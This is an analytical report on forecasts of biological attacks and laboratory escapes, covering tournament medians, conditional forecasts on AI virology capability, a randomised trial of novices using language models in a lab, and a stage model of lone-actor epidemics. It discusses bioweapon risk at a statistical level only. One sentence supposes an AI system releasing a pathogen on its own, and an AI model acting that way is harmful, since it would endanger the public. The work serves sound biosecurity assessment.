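The same dispute arose over pathogens escaping from laboratories, where forecasters could count confirmed escapes, suspected ones or near misses. For future events, the organisers resolved it by counting in fractions. If a panel of experts thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an outbreak came from a laboratory, the outbreak counts as 0.3 of an event. Databases of biological attacks could treat doubtful cases the same way, instead of either including or excluding them.

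Williams reports the medians as expected numbers of events by 2050. Dividing them by the 28 years from 2022 gives approximate yearly rates:

| Event | Experts, by 2050 | Superforecasters, by 2050 | Experts, per year | Superforecasters, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-state attack, over 1,000 deaths | 2 | 1 | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| State attack, over 1,000 deaths | 1.4 | 1 | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| Non-state attack, over 100,000 deaths | 0 | 0.038 | 0 | 0.14% |
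| State attack, over 100,000 deaths | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.54% |
| Laboratory escape, over 1,000 deaths | 0.5 | 0.68 | 1.8% | 2.4% |

The tournament's forecasts for non-state attacks with 1,000 deaths are surprisingly high. Laplace's rule gives 1.9 percent a year after 50 years without an attack, or about half an attack in 28 years. The superforecasters' median is nearly twice that, and the experts' is nearly four times. The experts' rate, 7.1 percent a year, exceeds the 6 percent upper limit from the rule of three. If attacks had come at that rate for the past 50 years, the chance of seeing none would have been about 3 percent. So the experts can hardly have meant that the old rate would continue. Either they expected such attacks to become much more common, or their numbers shouldn't be taken quite literally.

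These forecasts would still look high if the base rate counted attempts. The two groups in Carus's record that clearly wanted mass death, R.I.S.E. and Aum Shinrikyo, were both active in the last three decades of the twentieth century. If such groups kept appearing at that pace, there would be about two more by 2050. Matching the experts' median forecast would require all of them to kill more than 1,000 people with a biological weapon, and matching the superforecasters' median would require half of them to. Neither R.I.S.E. nor Aum Shinrikyo is known to have killed anyone that way. Other groups may have had the same aim undetected, but they would also have failed.

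For attacks with more than 100,000 deaths, the superforecasters' median is about a fourteenth of what Laplace's rule gives, because the rule doesn't distinguish 1,000 deaths from 100,000. Their two medians imply that a non-state attack becomes about five times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. The equivalent factor was 24 in JASON's curve for terrorism in general, and about three in the power law for chemical and biological terrorism that badly overpredicted past deaths. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it suggests that the superforecasters thought a large biological attack was unusually likely to be enormous. That is reasonable for contagious agents, though nothing in the record of attacks directly supports it.

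### Reasons to go up and reasons to stay low

Forecasters moved above zero mainly because of technology. Most teams thought that pathogens would become easier to make or alter, so more people would be able to create a dangerous one. Several forecasters added that creating such a pathogen would be easier than defending against it. In its write-up, one team distinguished disagreement about how hard it is to engineer a virus lethal enough to meet the question's terms from disagreement about how likely an attacker is to use such a virus successfully once it exists. A forecaster can expect rapid progress in biology and still give a low forecast because they doubt that an attacker would succeed in using the virus.

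Those doubts were mostly about strategic value. Many forecasters thought attackers would prefer other weapons, for much the same reasons that Olvera's interviewees gave. Others replied that a state without nuclear weapons might want a biological one as a deterrent, that some non-state groups might want to kill everyone, and that technology could make biological weapons cheaper and easier to target.

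Doubts about strategic value apply least to groups that want mass death, and they don't obviously apply to laboratory escapes, which need no attacker. That may be part of why the superforecasters expected more deaths on the largest scale from states than from terrorists, and why they put laboratory escapes at more than half the rate of non-state attacks with 1,000 deaths. Williams doesn't report their reasons in that much detail.

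Williams's summary of these arguments contains no calculation that leads from zero attacks to one or two. The forecasters gave reasons for raising their estimates or keeping them low, but a reader can't tell how much each reason contributed. Someone who thinks they exaggerated the growth in the number of capable people therefore can't remove that factor and see how the estimate would change.

The forecasters treated the record of natural pandemics just as loosely, though it is much richer than the record of bioterrorism. Teams usually put the historical rate of pandemics that kill more than 1 percent of humanity within five years at 0.1 to 0.5 percent a year, and most often at 0.3 to 0.35 percent. Several noted that this implies a 20 to 24 percent chance of such a pandemic by 2100, but the median forecast was 3.6 percent among superforecasters and 8.1 percent among experts. Forecasters cited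 vaccines, antibiotics and better disease surveillance as reasons to go below the historical rate. One team observed that many of the worst epidemics had struck populations never before exposed to the disease, as when smallpox reached the Americas, and that such populations are now scarce. Teams listed more travel, ageing populations and changes in land use as reasons to go higher, but often didn't say how they had weighed one consideration against another.

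Because of technology, the forecasters ended far below the base rate for natural pandemics and far above it for deliberate attacks. Both adjustments could be right, since vaccines can limit a pandemic and laboratory methods can help an attacker. But the base rate did little to constrain either forecast.

The historical record may have limited disagreement between the tournament's experts and superforecasters. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from causes such as asteroids were nearly identical, at about 0.004 percent, and Karger suggests that this is because people can estimate a base rate for such causes. Their medians were also close for a natural pathogen killing at least 10 percent of humanity by 2100, at 0.85 percent for the experts and 1 percent for the superforecasters. For an engineered pathogen killing that many, the medians were 3 percent and 0.8 percent,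 nearly a fourfold difference. For extinction by an engineered pathogen, where the groups had the least historical evidence, the medians were 1 percent and 0.01 percent, a hundredfold difference.

### The experts' count of zero

The experts expected more attacks with 1,000 deaths than the superforecasters did, but their median for attacks with more than 100,000 deaths was zero, for both states and terrorists. This is hard to reconcile with their other answers. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) gives the median forecasts for an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1 percent of humanity, or about 80 million people, within five years. The experts put the chance at 8 percent by 2050 and 10.25 percent by 2100, compared with 1.5 percent and 4 percent for the superforecasters.

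Clancy converts these answers into yearly risks. For the experts, the risk is about 0.18 percent a year before 2030, 0.35 percent from 2030 to 2050 and 0.05 percent after that. He considers the rise weak evidence that forecasters expect a dangerous period ahead, because the changes are small compared with the differences between forecasters. If these figures reflect what the experts believed, they placed most of the danger before 2050, even though they expected no attack in those years to kill as many as 100,000 people.

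The superforecasters' answers are much more consistent with each other. They expected about 0.19 attacks with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050, counting attacks by both states and terrorists. Their 1.5 percent forecast for an engineered pathogen killing 80 million people requires only about one in 13 of those attacks to involve such a pathogen, and fewer if some of these pathogens escape by accident.

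Accidents might also make the experts' answers consistent, because an engineered pathogen that leaks from a laboratory is not a weapon. The experts expected 0.5 escapes with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050. To produce an 8 percent risk without any attack, about one in six of those escapes would have to involve an engineered pathogen and kill 80 million people. That is possible, but it would be an odd view for someone who thought no attacker would kill 100,000 people. Williams suggests two other explanations. The experts may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes to disaster, or they may have been thinking of a route that the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own.

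How people answer questions about counts could also explain it. Someone who thinks there is a 30 percent chance of one large attack, and almost no chance of two, should give 0.3 as the expected number, but might answer zero if asked how many attacks there will be, because zero is the most likely number. Under the Poisson model, the median number of attacks is zero for any expected number up to 0.69, or about 2.5 percent a year. The superforecasters' median answer of 0.038 shows that at least some of them used fractions, but the experts' answers of 2 and 0 look more like whole-number guesses. If so, the experts' answer of 2 for attacks with 1,000 deaths could mean anything from 6 to 9.5 percent a year.

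Medians can also be inconsistent with each other even when each person's answers are consistent. A median of zero means that at least half of those who answered gave zero, and a median of 8 percent means that at least half gave 8 percent or more, but these could be largely different people. Most of the biology questions were optional, so different experts may have answered different ones.

These last two explanations could both be true without the experts holding strange beliefs about biology, and together they make the zero a poor summary of what the experts thought. Quoting the zero without the 8 percent would wrongly suggest that experts ruled out very large attacks.

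### Who the forecasters were

Eight of the 14 biorisk experts were graduate students and one was a professor. Six worked on health security, while only one specialised in synthetic biology and one in bioengineering. Seven of the 14 completed the final survey, which is the source of the 3 percent estimate for an engineered pathogen that kills a tenth of humanity. That estimate is the median, so it is the fourth-highest of seven answers, and the reasoning behind it can't be checked because the survey did not ask for any.

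The institute recruited some of the experts through organisations that work on existential risk and through a forum for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about human extinction is common. According to the full report, as quoted in readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42 percent of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample and says they may have been younger than people usually expect experts to be. The institute suspects that its biorisk experts worried more about catastrophe than people at an ordinary health security conference would. If so, part of the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts reflects who agreed to take part.

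The superforecasters have a different weakness. They earned their reputation on short-run questions, mostly about events that were neither very likely nor very unlikely. Karger says that nobody yet knows how best to ask people for very low probabilities. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, their estimates were about six orders of magnitude lower than when it asked for percentages. One of its employees expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities, but the institute had not tested this. Even a small part of that effect would noticeably change a figure like 0.01 percent.

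Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and rewards for good arguments. They think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, since nobody would soon prove them wrong. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for biology and nuclear war. That could reflect a general sense of how fragile the world is, or a belief that AI will make the other dangers worse. Either way, it suggests that the history of biological attacks was not the main difference between worried and relaxed forecasters.

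Some of the discussion was also limited. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One participant recalled spending 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting most of the details in the meantime.

Clancy nevertheless thinks there is about a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth than the experts. One of his reasons is that participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe. But it is unclear how far skill at predicting what people will say carries over to judging pathogens. The two groups have also performed about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

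The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that participants made their last updates on 31 October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, so participants had not seen the public use chatbots for scientific advice, and their forecasts do not reflect any of the later evidence on uplift.

The medians are not estimates for a world without AI, because the tournament asked for forecasts that took everything into account, including technology that did not yet exist. Its AI experts expected an advanced AI system by 2046 and its superforecasters by 2060, so some of the people who forecast attacks up to 2050 had presumably already allowed for AI. An analyst who uses the superforecasters' 0.14 percent a year as a base rate and multiplies it by an estimate of AI's effect may count that effect twice. Separating AI's effect from the base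 rate requires conditional forecasts, which the institute collected in a later survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

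## How do experts' forecasts change if AI reaches given capabilities?

Researchers can measure how much forecasters think AI matters by asking them for the probability of the same event twice, first with no assumptions and then assuming that AI has reached a stated capability. The second answer is a conditional forecast. For example, a homeowner might put the chance of a flooded cellar next week at 2 percent, but at 30 percent if the river bursts its banks. The gap shows how much she thinks the river matters, and she can give both numbers without knowing whether the river will burst its banks.

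Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asking 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028.

### The 2025 study

With no assumption about AI, the median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent for the year. The experts then considered 13 scenarios in which language models had reached some capability by early 2026. The median rose to 1.5 percent in the scenario where a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's test of laboratory troubleshooting. Some of the other scenarios raised it by about as much. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, the superforecasters gave similar answers.

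The experts also judged how much safeguards would help. In a scenario where AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, their median forecast was 1.25 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also kept their best models closed and protected them against users who try to get around the safeguards, and major economies required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Together these measures removed about nine-tenths of the forecast increase. The 0.4 percent figure assumes that nobody can download a frontier model and strip out its safeguards, so it doesn't apply if only some companies take these precautions.

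The experts were better qualified than the tournament's biorisk group, most of whom were graduate students. More than three-quarters had doctorates, and 59 percent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. However, *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a critique of such surveys, notes that the organisers approached about 1,500 experts and only 3 percent finished. The invitation told them to expect five to 15 hours of work. People willing to spend that long on the subject probably find it more pressing than those who declined, which could inflate both the 0.3 percent forecast and the rise to 1.5 percent. The superforecasters gave similar answers, which is some reassurance because the institute chose them for their results in geopolitical tournaments and not for an interest in biology.

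Forecasters also disagree far more than the median suggests. When the institute put a similar question to 77 forecasters later in 2025, the median was again 0.3 percent, but a quarter of them answered 0.005 percent or less and another quarter answered 1 percent or more. A rate of 0.005 percent means one such epidemic in 20,000 years, and 1 percent means one in a century. The answers of these two groups differ by a factor of at least 200, compared with the fivefold effect of AI in the earlier 2025 study.

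### A condition met years early

Most participants in the 2025 study expected AI to match the top team of virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then measured how teams of virologists scored, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team by April 2025. AI had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

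Matching a team is harder than beating most individuals, since team members can cover each other's gaps. The individual comparison was also demanding. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that the virologists o3 outscored were answering questions in their own specialties.

Models have since done well on other kinds of tests, so o3's result was not specific to the virology test. That test only asks questions, whereas *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives AI agents multi-step tasks that combine biology with software. By June 2026, leading models had matched or exceeded human experts on *ABC-Bench*.

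### Why the current risk is not automatically 1.5 percent

Under the ordinary rules of probability, a forecaster who learns only that a condition is true should adopt their conditional forecast. An expert who said 1.5 percent should therefore now believe 1.5 percent for 2028. However, the expert may also have learned other things that change the forecast.

Someone who expected AI to pass the virology test in the 2030s and has to imagine it passing in early 2026 will probably imagine faster progress all round. Suppose she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a model this good at the test could also guide a beginner through laboratory work. She puts the yearly risk at 1.8 percent if it could and 0.3 percent if it could not. Her conditional forecast is

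0.8 × 1.8% + 0.2 × 0.3% = 1.5%

Then a model passes the test, but the forecaster also sees evidence that beginners get little help from it. If she now puts the chance that it can guide them at 20 percent, her estimate falls to 0.6 percent. She hasn't contradicted herself, because her new estimate also reflects the evidence about beginners.

The study's medians suggest that experts treated the test as a sign of wider AI progress. Their median forecast was 1.5 percent if AI matched virologists on the test, but only 1.25 percent if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. If the test mattered only as evidence that AI could help people in the laboratory, the forecast for the influenza scenario should have been much higher. Some experts may instead have thought that a model good at troubleshooting would mainly help trained scientists, whom the influenza scenario leaves out.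 The difference could also be noise in a sample of 46, although it is still odd that the influenza figure was not clearly higher.

A forecaster may also decide, after a model passes a test, that the test mattered less than she had thought. This is sometimes a fair correction and sometimes an excuse for not changing her mind, and it's hard to tell which unless she wrote down in advance what she would conclude from each result.

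Psychology experiments give a reason to expect an error in the other direction. In three experiments reported in *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) found that people change their other beliefs less when they suppose something is true than when they learn that it is. If experts behave the same way, those who said 1.5 percent when they imagined the condition might give a higher number now that it has happened. But the experiments tested ordinary judgments, and forecasts of very rare disasters may not follow the same pattern.

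Like the tournament's medians, the 0.3 percent already allows for AI, because it includes some chance that AI would reach the capability. If p is the chance that a forecaster gave the condition, and r is the risk she saw if AI failed to meet it, then

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r

Since r can't be negative, p can be at most 20 percent, which fits with most participants expecting the capability after 2030. If p is 10 percent, r is about 0.17 percent, and an epidemic would be nine times as likely with the capability as without it, not five times. The formula holds for one consistent person and only loosely for medians, but it shows why multiplying a historical rate by five would misuse the study.

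### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of beginners by Active Site, a nonprofit that studies how AI affects biology. Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them access to an equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally screen out dangerous requests.

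The participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and the judges did not know which group had produced each result. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have either cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the 6.6 percent rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

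Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled the results of all five tasks, which gave them many more successes to compare. In this analysis, AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further through the work. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more participants completed the step with AI than without it. They chose the pooled analysis after the trial, so it deserves less trust than a planned one. Still, the models of mid-2025 probably helped beginners a little but did not make success on the average task several times as likely.

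The trial was in some ways easier than a real attack, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, avoid detection or combine the separate tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks of four-hour sessions and could not study at home, while a determined attacker might have years. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says it is not yet known whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect.

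### Bad advice and clumsy hands

At first sight, the result supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that instructions can't replace manual skill. Both groups called YouTube their most useful resource, ahead of any single language model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. People with access to the models lost confidence in them between weeks two and eight, while people without access became more convinced that the models would have helped them.

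But much of the advice was wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported what researchers at SecureBio and RAND had found in the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. Many people in the AI group had started hands-on work with a plan that could not have succeeded, however skilled they were. The original analysis had counted many of them as having passed the planning stage, so their later failures looked like failures of technique.

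The models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so Rodriguez and colleagues think a new trial could find a larger effect. Some participants would have failed at the lab work even with perfect advice, and the reanalysis can't show how many. But it does weaken the case for treating the trial as a measurement of tacit knowledge.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, although GovAI recommends running such trials every six months. The best evidence on beginners in a laboratory is therefore more than a year old, and the models used have since improved at the point where many participants went wrong.

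### What forecasters expected and how they revised

Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The medians for completing all three core tasks were as follows:

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
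| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated the beginners most, and may have forgotten how hard it was to learn. But they expected AI to help less, in relative terms, than the superforecasters did. Going by their median forecasts, AI would raise the success rate by a third, which is almost exactly what the pooled analysis estimated for the core tasks (1.32 times, with a wide interval). The superforecasters were closer on the absolute rates but expected AI to double them. All of these differences are uncertain because there were only 17 virologists.

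Forecasters expected AI to take at least five years longer than it did to match virologists on a test, but they also expected it to help beginners in the laboratory more than it did. This is a good reason not to infer laboratory ability directly from test scores.

The survey also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, a slightly broader definition than the 2025 study used. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results. Their median forecast fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, nine raised them and 30 did not change theirs. They had also seen each other's forecasts by then, so the trial may not account for the whole change.

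The small change in the median makes sense. A forecaster who had put the risk at 0.3 percent partly because of states, trained scientists or accidents had no reason to drop that part of the estimate after learning that undergraduates struggle with laboratory work.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters in advance what they would conclude from a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5 percent of the internet group, their median risk estimate would be 0.7 percent. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3 percent. So a fivefold increase in beginners' success would only slightly more than double the estimated risk.

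One way to interpret those numbers is to assume that a share s of the original 0.3 percent risk comes from beginners, that their contribution grows in proportion to their success rate, and that nothing else changes. A fivefold increase in their success rate then multiplies the total risk by 1 + 4s, so a rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent implies that s is about 33 percent. The 1.3 percent forecast for a tenfold increase implies about 37 percent. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but their medians are consistent with roughly a third of the original risk coming from people who lack skills that AI could provide.

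The answers also agree with the 2025 study on one point. Forecasters gave 1.3 percent if half of the beginners in a trial succeeded, and experts gave 1.25 percent if half of all non-experts could make influenza. The 1.5 percent given for a test result alone again looks too high, unless respondents took that result as a sign of much broader capabilities.

Most forecasters did not expect large gains soon. After they saw the 2025 results, their median predictions for the AI group were 7 percent in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030. They made these predictions before the reanalysis showed how many failures had begun with bad advice, and both figures now look low.

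### Accidents and the historical base rate

Both surveys covered more than terrorism. Parry and colleagues define "human-caused" to include accidental releases, such as laboratory leaks, as well as deliberate ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2025 study uses the term without defining it, but Williams worked on both surveys and the wording is the same, so the 2025 study probably counts accidents too.

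If accidents count, it would be wrong to compare the 0.3 percent with a historical record of zero, because at least two pandemics may have started with one. The origin of COVID-19 is disputed, and the influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 closely resembled strains from the 1950s, which led many scientists to suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial.

In Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Covid Origins* (2024), superforecasters judging the origin of COVID-19 frequently compared how often pandemics had begun in animals with how often pathogens had leaked from laboratories. They saw problems with both rates, because natural outbreaks may be getting more common as people move into places where they once rarely met wild animals, and modern genetic engineering is too recent to have an established rate of leaks. *Superforecasting the Origins of the Covid-19 Pandemic* gives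 their overall estimate as 74 percent for a natural origin, leaving about a quarter for a research accident or some other cause.

If COVID-19 counts as a quarter of a human-caused epidemic, under the tournament's rule for doubtful events, the rate over 50 years is

0.25 / 50 = 0.5% a year

The base rate is 0.5 percent a year over 50 years and 0.25 percent over 100 years. The experts' 0.3 percent is between these figures, so it is an ordinary estimate for a question that includes accidents, though it would be high for terrorism alone. A forecaster who also gave the 1977 influenza an even chance of a human origin, and thought it had killed more than 100,000 people, would count three-quarters of an event in 50 years, or 1.5 percent a year. That is the same as the experts' forecast for a world in which AI had matched the virologists.

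A forecaster reasons in a circle by judging that COVID-19 was probably natural because leaks rarely cause pandemics, and then citing COVID-19 as further evidence that leaks rarely cause pandemics. Any new evidence has to come from the investigation of the outbreak itself.

The forecasts also include accidents, which scientists who handle dangerous pathogens could cause without help from a language model, so part of the 0.3 percent would remain even if AI gave attackers no help. But accidents in established laboratories probably account for little of the rise in the influenza scenario. Such laboratories would usually pass the screening of customers and orders, so if experts had expected most of the extra epidemics to start there, their median forecast would hardly have fallen back to 0.4 percent with screening and model safeguards in place.

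## How do analysts build an estimate when no past event fits?

The 2025 surveys asked experts for one overall probability of a human-caused epidemic, which makes it hard to see where experts disagree. An analyst can instead break the event into stages, estimate the probability of each and multiply them. Righetti built such a model for an event that has never happened, in which one to five people, acting without orders from a state or terrorist organisation, start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

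Analysts have figures for some of these stages, such as how many people earn biology doctorates, how often violent plots fail and how many people natural epidemics kill, even though they cannot count epidemics started by lone attackers.

### The six inputs

The model multiplies six numbers:

expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × yearly intent × escalation × deaths per epidemic

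The first three inputs give the number of people who could make a dangerous virus, overcome practical obstacles and avoid the police. Yearly intent is the share who would spend at least a month trying in a given year. Escalation is the chance that a release kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti estimates the first four inputs separately for three groups of people who could afford the attempt.

| Input | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else | Main evidence |
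|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | Statistics on degrees and wealth |
| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.05% | Expert opinion |
| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% | Past plots and other crimes |
| Yearly intent, per million people | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Past cases and substitutes for them |
| Escalation | 20% | 20% | 20% | Private conversations with experts |
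| Deaths per epidemic (mean) | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Natural epidemics |

The summary tables label the operational figures as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but Righetti's explanation and totals use them as the share who would succeed. About a third of capable biologists and three-quarters of everyone else would therefore fail at this stage.

To estimate operational success, he started from the 20 percent of biological plots in the Maryland data that obtained an agent, and compared that figure with success rates for other crimes. Only two of 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War injured their target, while 18 of 23 elaborate robberies succeeded. He then raised the figure for science graduates, because anyone who had managed the laboratory work would probably be more capable and determined than a typical plotter. He writes that he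 raised it to 50 percent, but the model uses 26 percent.

Righetti had almost no history to draw on for laboratory success, and the experts he interviewed disagreed strongly. Success depends partly on how long an attacker would keep trying. To estimate that, he looked at terrorist plots and, as a rough check, at diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. He settled on a rule that half of the people drop out each time the required effort doubles. Of those willing to work for one month, about a third would last three months and a twelfth a year. Median survey answers implied that 85 percent of successes among science graduates would come from people who put in at least six months. An AI system would therefore have to make success possible within a few months to help most of those who try.

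The escalation figure is the hardest to check, because he leaves out details that might help an attacker. He multiplies a 40 percent chance that at least one known virus would be suitable, a 50 percent chance that the attacker would choose such a virus, and an 80 percent chance that it would then spread. The result is 16 percent, which he rounds to 20.

He based the number of deaths per epidemic on studies of natural epidemics, one of which uses data going back to 1600. Most of the estimates he compared put the average at 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, but excluding epidemics that killed more than 100 million people lowers it to between 400,000 and 1.1 million. His 90 percent range runs from 100,000 to 10 million deaths, so nearly all the epidemics in the model kill at least 100,000 people, although the definition requires only 10,000.

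### Substitutes for a record of intent

The record of bioterrorism is most useful for estimating yearly intent, but it contains very few people who clearly wanted to cause an epidemic. Righetti therefore compared several reference classes, some of them unrelated to biology. He expressed each as attempts per million person-years (one person-year is one person observed for one year).

| Reference class | Attempts per million person-years | Use in the model |
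|---|---|---|
| Past attackers who might have chosen an epidemic weapon | 0.01 | Direct estimate |
| Plots to assassinate US presidents | 0.1 | Assumed to be about as common |
| Believers in ideologies that could justify an epidemic | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Lower bound |
| Survey answers about science graduates | 0.01 to 100 | Upper bound |
| Survey answers about biology PhDs | 1 to 100 | Upper bound |

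The first class contains about two cases in 30 years. Righetti divides them by 200 million person-years to get a rate of 0.01 per million person-years. But 20 million graduates over 30 years would make 600 million person-years, which lowers the rate to about 0.003. A smaller denominator is partly defensible because there used to be fewer graduates. In his appendix, Righetti also gets 0.01 from a list of 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents other than toxins, assuming that about half of them had degrees.

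He chose assassination plots as a class with more data. He thought attempts to cause an epidemic were probably at least ten times rarer, but also that databases miss many of them, so he assumed the two were about equally common.

The figure of 0.1 for assassination plots appears to be a mistake. There were 32 plots in nearly 80 years, in a country that averaged about 175 million adults. That is roughly 14 billion person-years, or 0.0023 plots per million person-years. The appendix gives almost the same rate, one plot per 400 million person-years, but the main text divides all 32 plots by 400 million person-years, which makes the rate about forty times too high.

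Righetti's estimate from ideologies starts with beliefs whose extreme versions might justify an epidemic, such as hatred of humanity, radical environmentalism and some apocalyptic faiths. He used polls and the size of online communities to estimate that about 450,000 Americans hold them. He then used data on jihadists, the far right and environmental activists to estimate how many would support violence and how many would act. The median result was one American attempt every ten years, or about 0.0005 per million person-years. He treats this as a lower bound because it covers only three ideologies and leaves out people without one.

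The survey answers came from the 2025 study by Williams and colleagues. Two respondents' answers implied that one person in 1,000 would try to cause an epidemic each year. Righetti suspected that some had misread the question, so he gave the survey less weight than the reference classes.

He settled on 0.03 for science graduates, with a 90 percent range from 0.003 to 0.3. His estimate is about three times the rate estimated from past attackers and a third of the rate estimated from assassination plots. He gave biology PhDs a rate ten times higher, citing Bruce Ivins and reasoning that they are more aware of biological weapons and more likely to expect success, which could make them more willing to try. Four of his reviewers thought technically trained people were less likely to become violent extremists, partly because they tend to be better off, and two argued the opposite.

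A rate of 0.03 per million is probably too high. Correcting the assassination rate to 0.0025 lowers the geometric mean of the two classes from about 0.03 to 0.005, and the appendix's overall estimate is lower still, at 0.001. A rate of 0.03 is also twice the rate at which American adults committed public mass shootings between 1976 and 2018. The shooting rate counts only completed attacks, while the 0.03 counts attempts, but it is still hard to believe that more people try to start an epidemic than commit a public mass shooting.

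At a rate of 0.03 attempts per million people a year, 20 million science graduates would make 0.6 attempts a year, or 18 in 30 years. The record contains about two people who might have made such an attempt, so if the rate is right, roughly eight out of nine attempts are missing from the record. That is possible, since many ricin cases may go unrecorded, but there is no evidence of it in the data. If the intent rates for all three groups were a sixth as high, the model's baseline would fall to about 0.025 percent a year, near the bottom of its published range.

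### From the inputs to the results

Righetti puts the chance that a lone attacker makes and releases a virus at about 1 percent a year. With the 20 percent chance of escalation, the chance of an epidemic is

1% × 20% = 0.2% a year

The full model's median estimate is an annual probability of 0.15 percent, or one epidemic in about 670 years, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 1.4 percent. These figures come from 100,000 simulation runs. In each run, a computer picked a value for every input from its range, multiplied the values for each group and added the results.

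Some of the gap between 0.2 and 0.15 percent may be rounding, since an attack chance of 0.75 percent would round to 1 percent. The median of a total can also differ from the sum of the medians. The median chances of an attack by the three groups are 0.35, 0.1 and 0.05 percent, which add up to 0.5 percent, but the median for all three together is about 1 percent. Each group's range extends much further above its median than below it, so in a typical run at least one group may come out unusually high, which raises the total.

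The discrepancy in deaths is larger. Multiplying 0.15 percent by 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths a year, but the model's estimate is about 2,000. The 2.5 million is a mean and the 2,000 is a median. If an epidemic were equally likely to kill 100,000, 1 million or 10 million people, the median would be 1 million, but the largest outcome would raise the mean to 3.7 million.

The mean is the right figure for deciding how much to spend on prevention, but Righetti uses the median for what he calls expected deaths. Most of his inputs follow lognormal distributions, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If his results do too, the published range implies a mean of about 9,000 deaths a year, more than four times his headline figure.

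He then assumes that AI passes two capability thresholds. AI passes the first if a randomised trial finds that it raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make influenza virus. It passes the second if it helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges scores 7 out of 9. Teams in RAND's experiment that had only the internet averaged about 3.5 on the same scale.

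| | Baseline | AI passes both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack, Righetti | 89,000 [23,000 to 405,000] | 981,000 [206,000 to 4.9 million] |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% [0.02 to 1.4] | 1.0% [0.15 to 13] |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% [0.01 to 1] | 0.6% [0.1 to 3.3] |
| Deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 [146 to 35,000] | 14,000 [1,200 to 305,000] |
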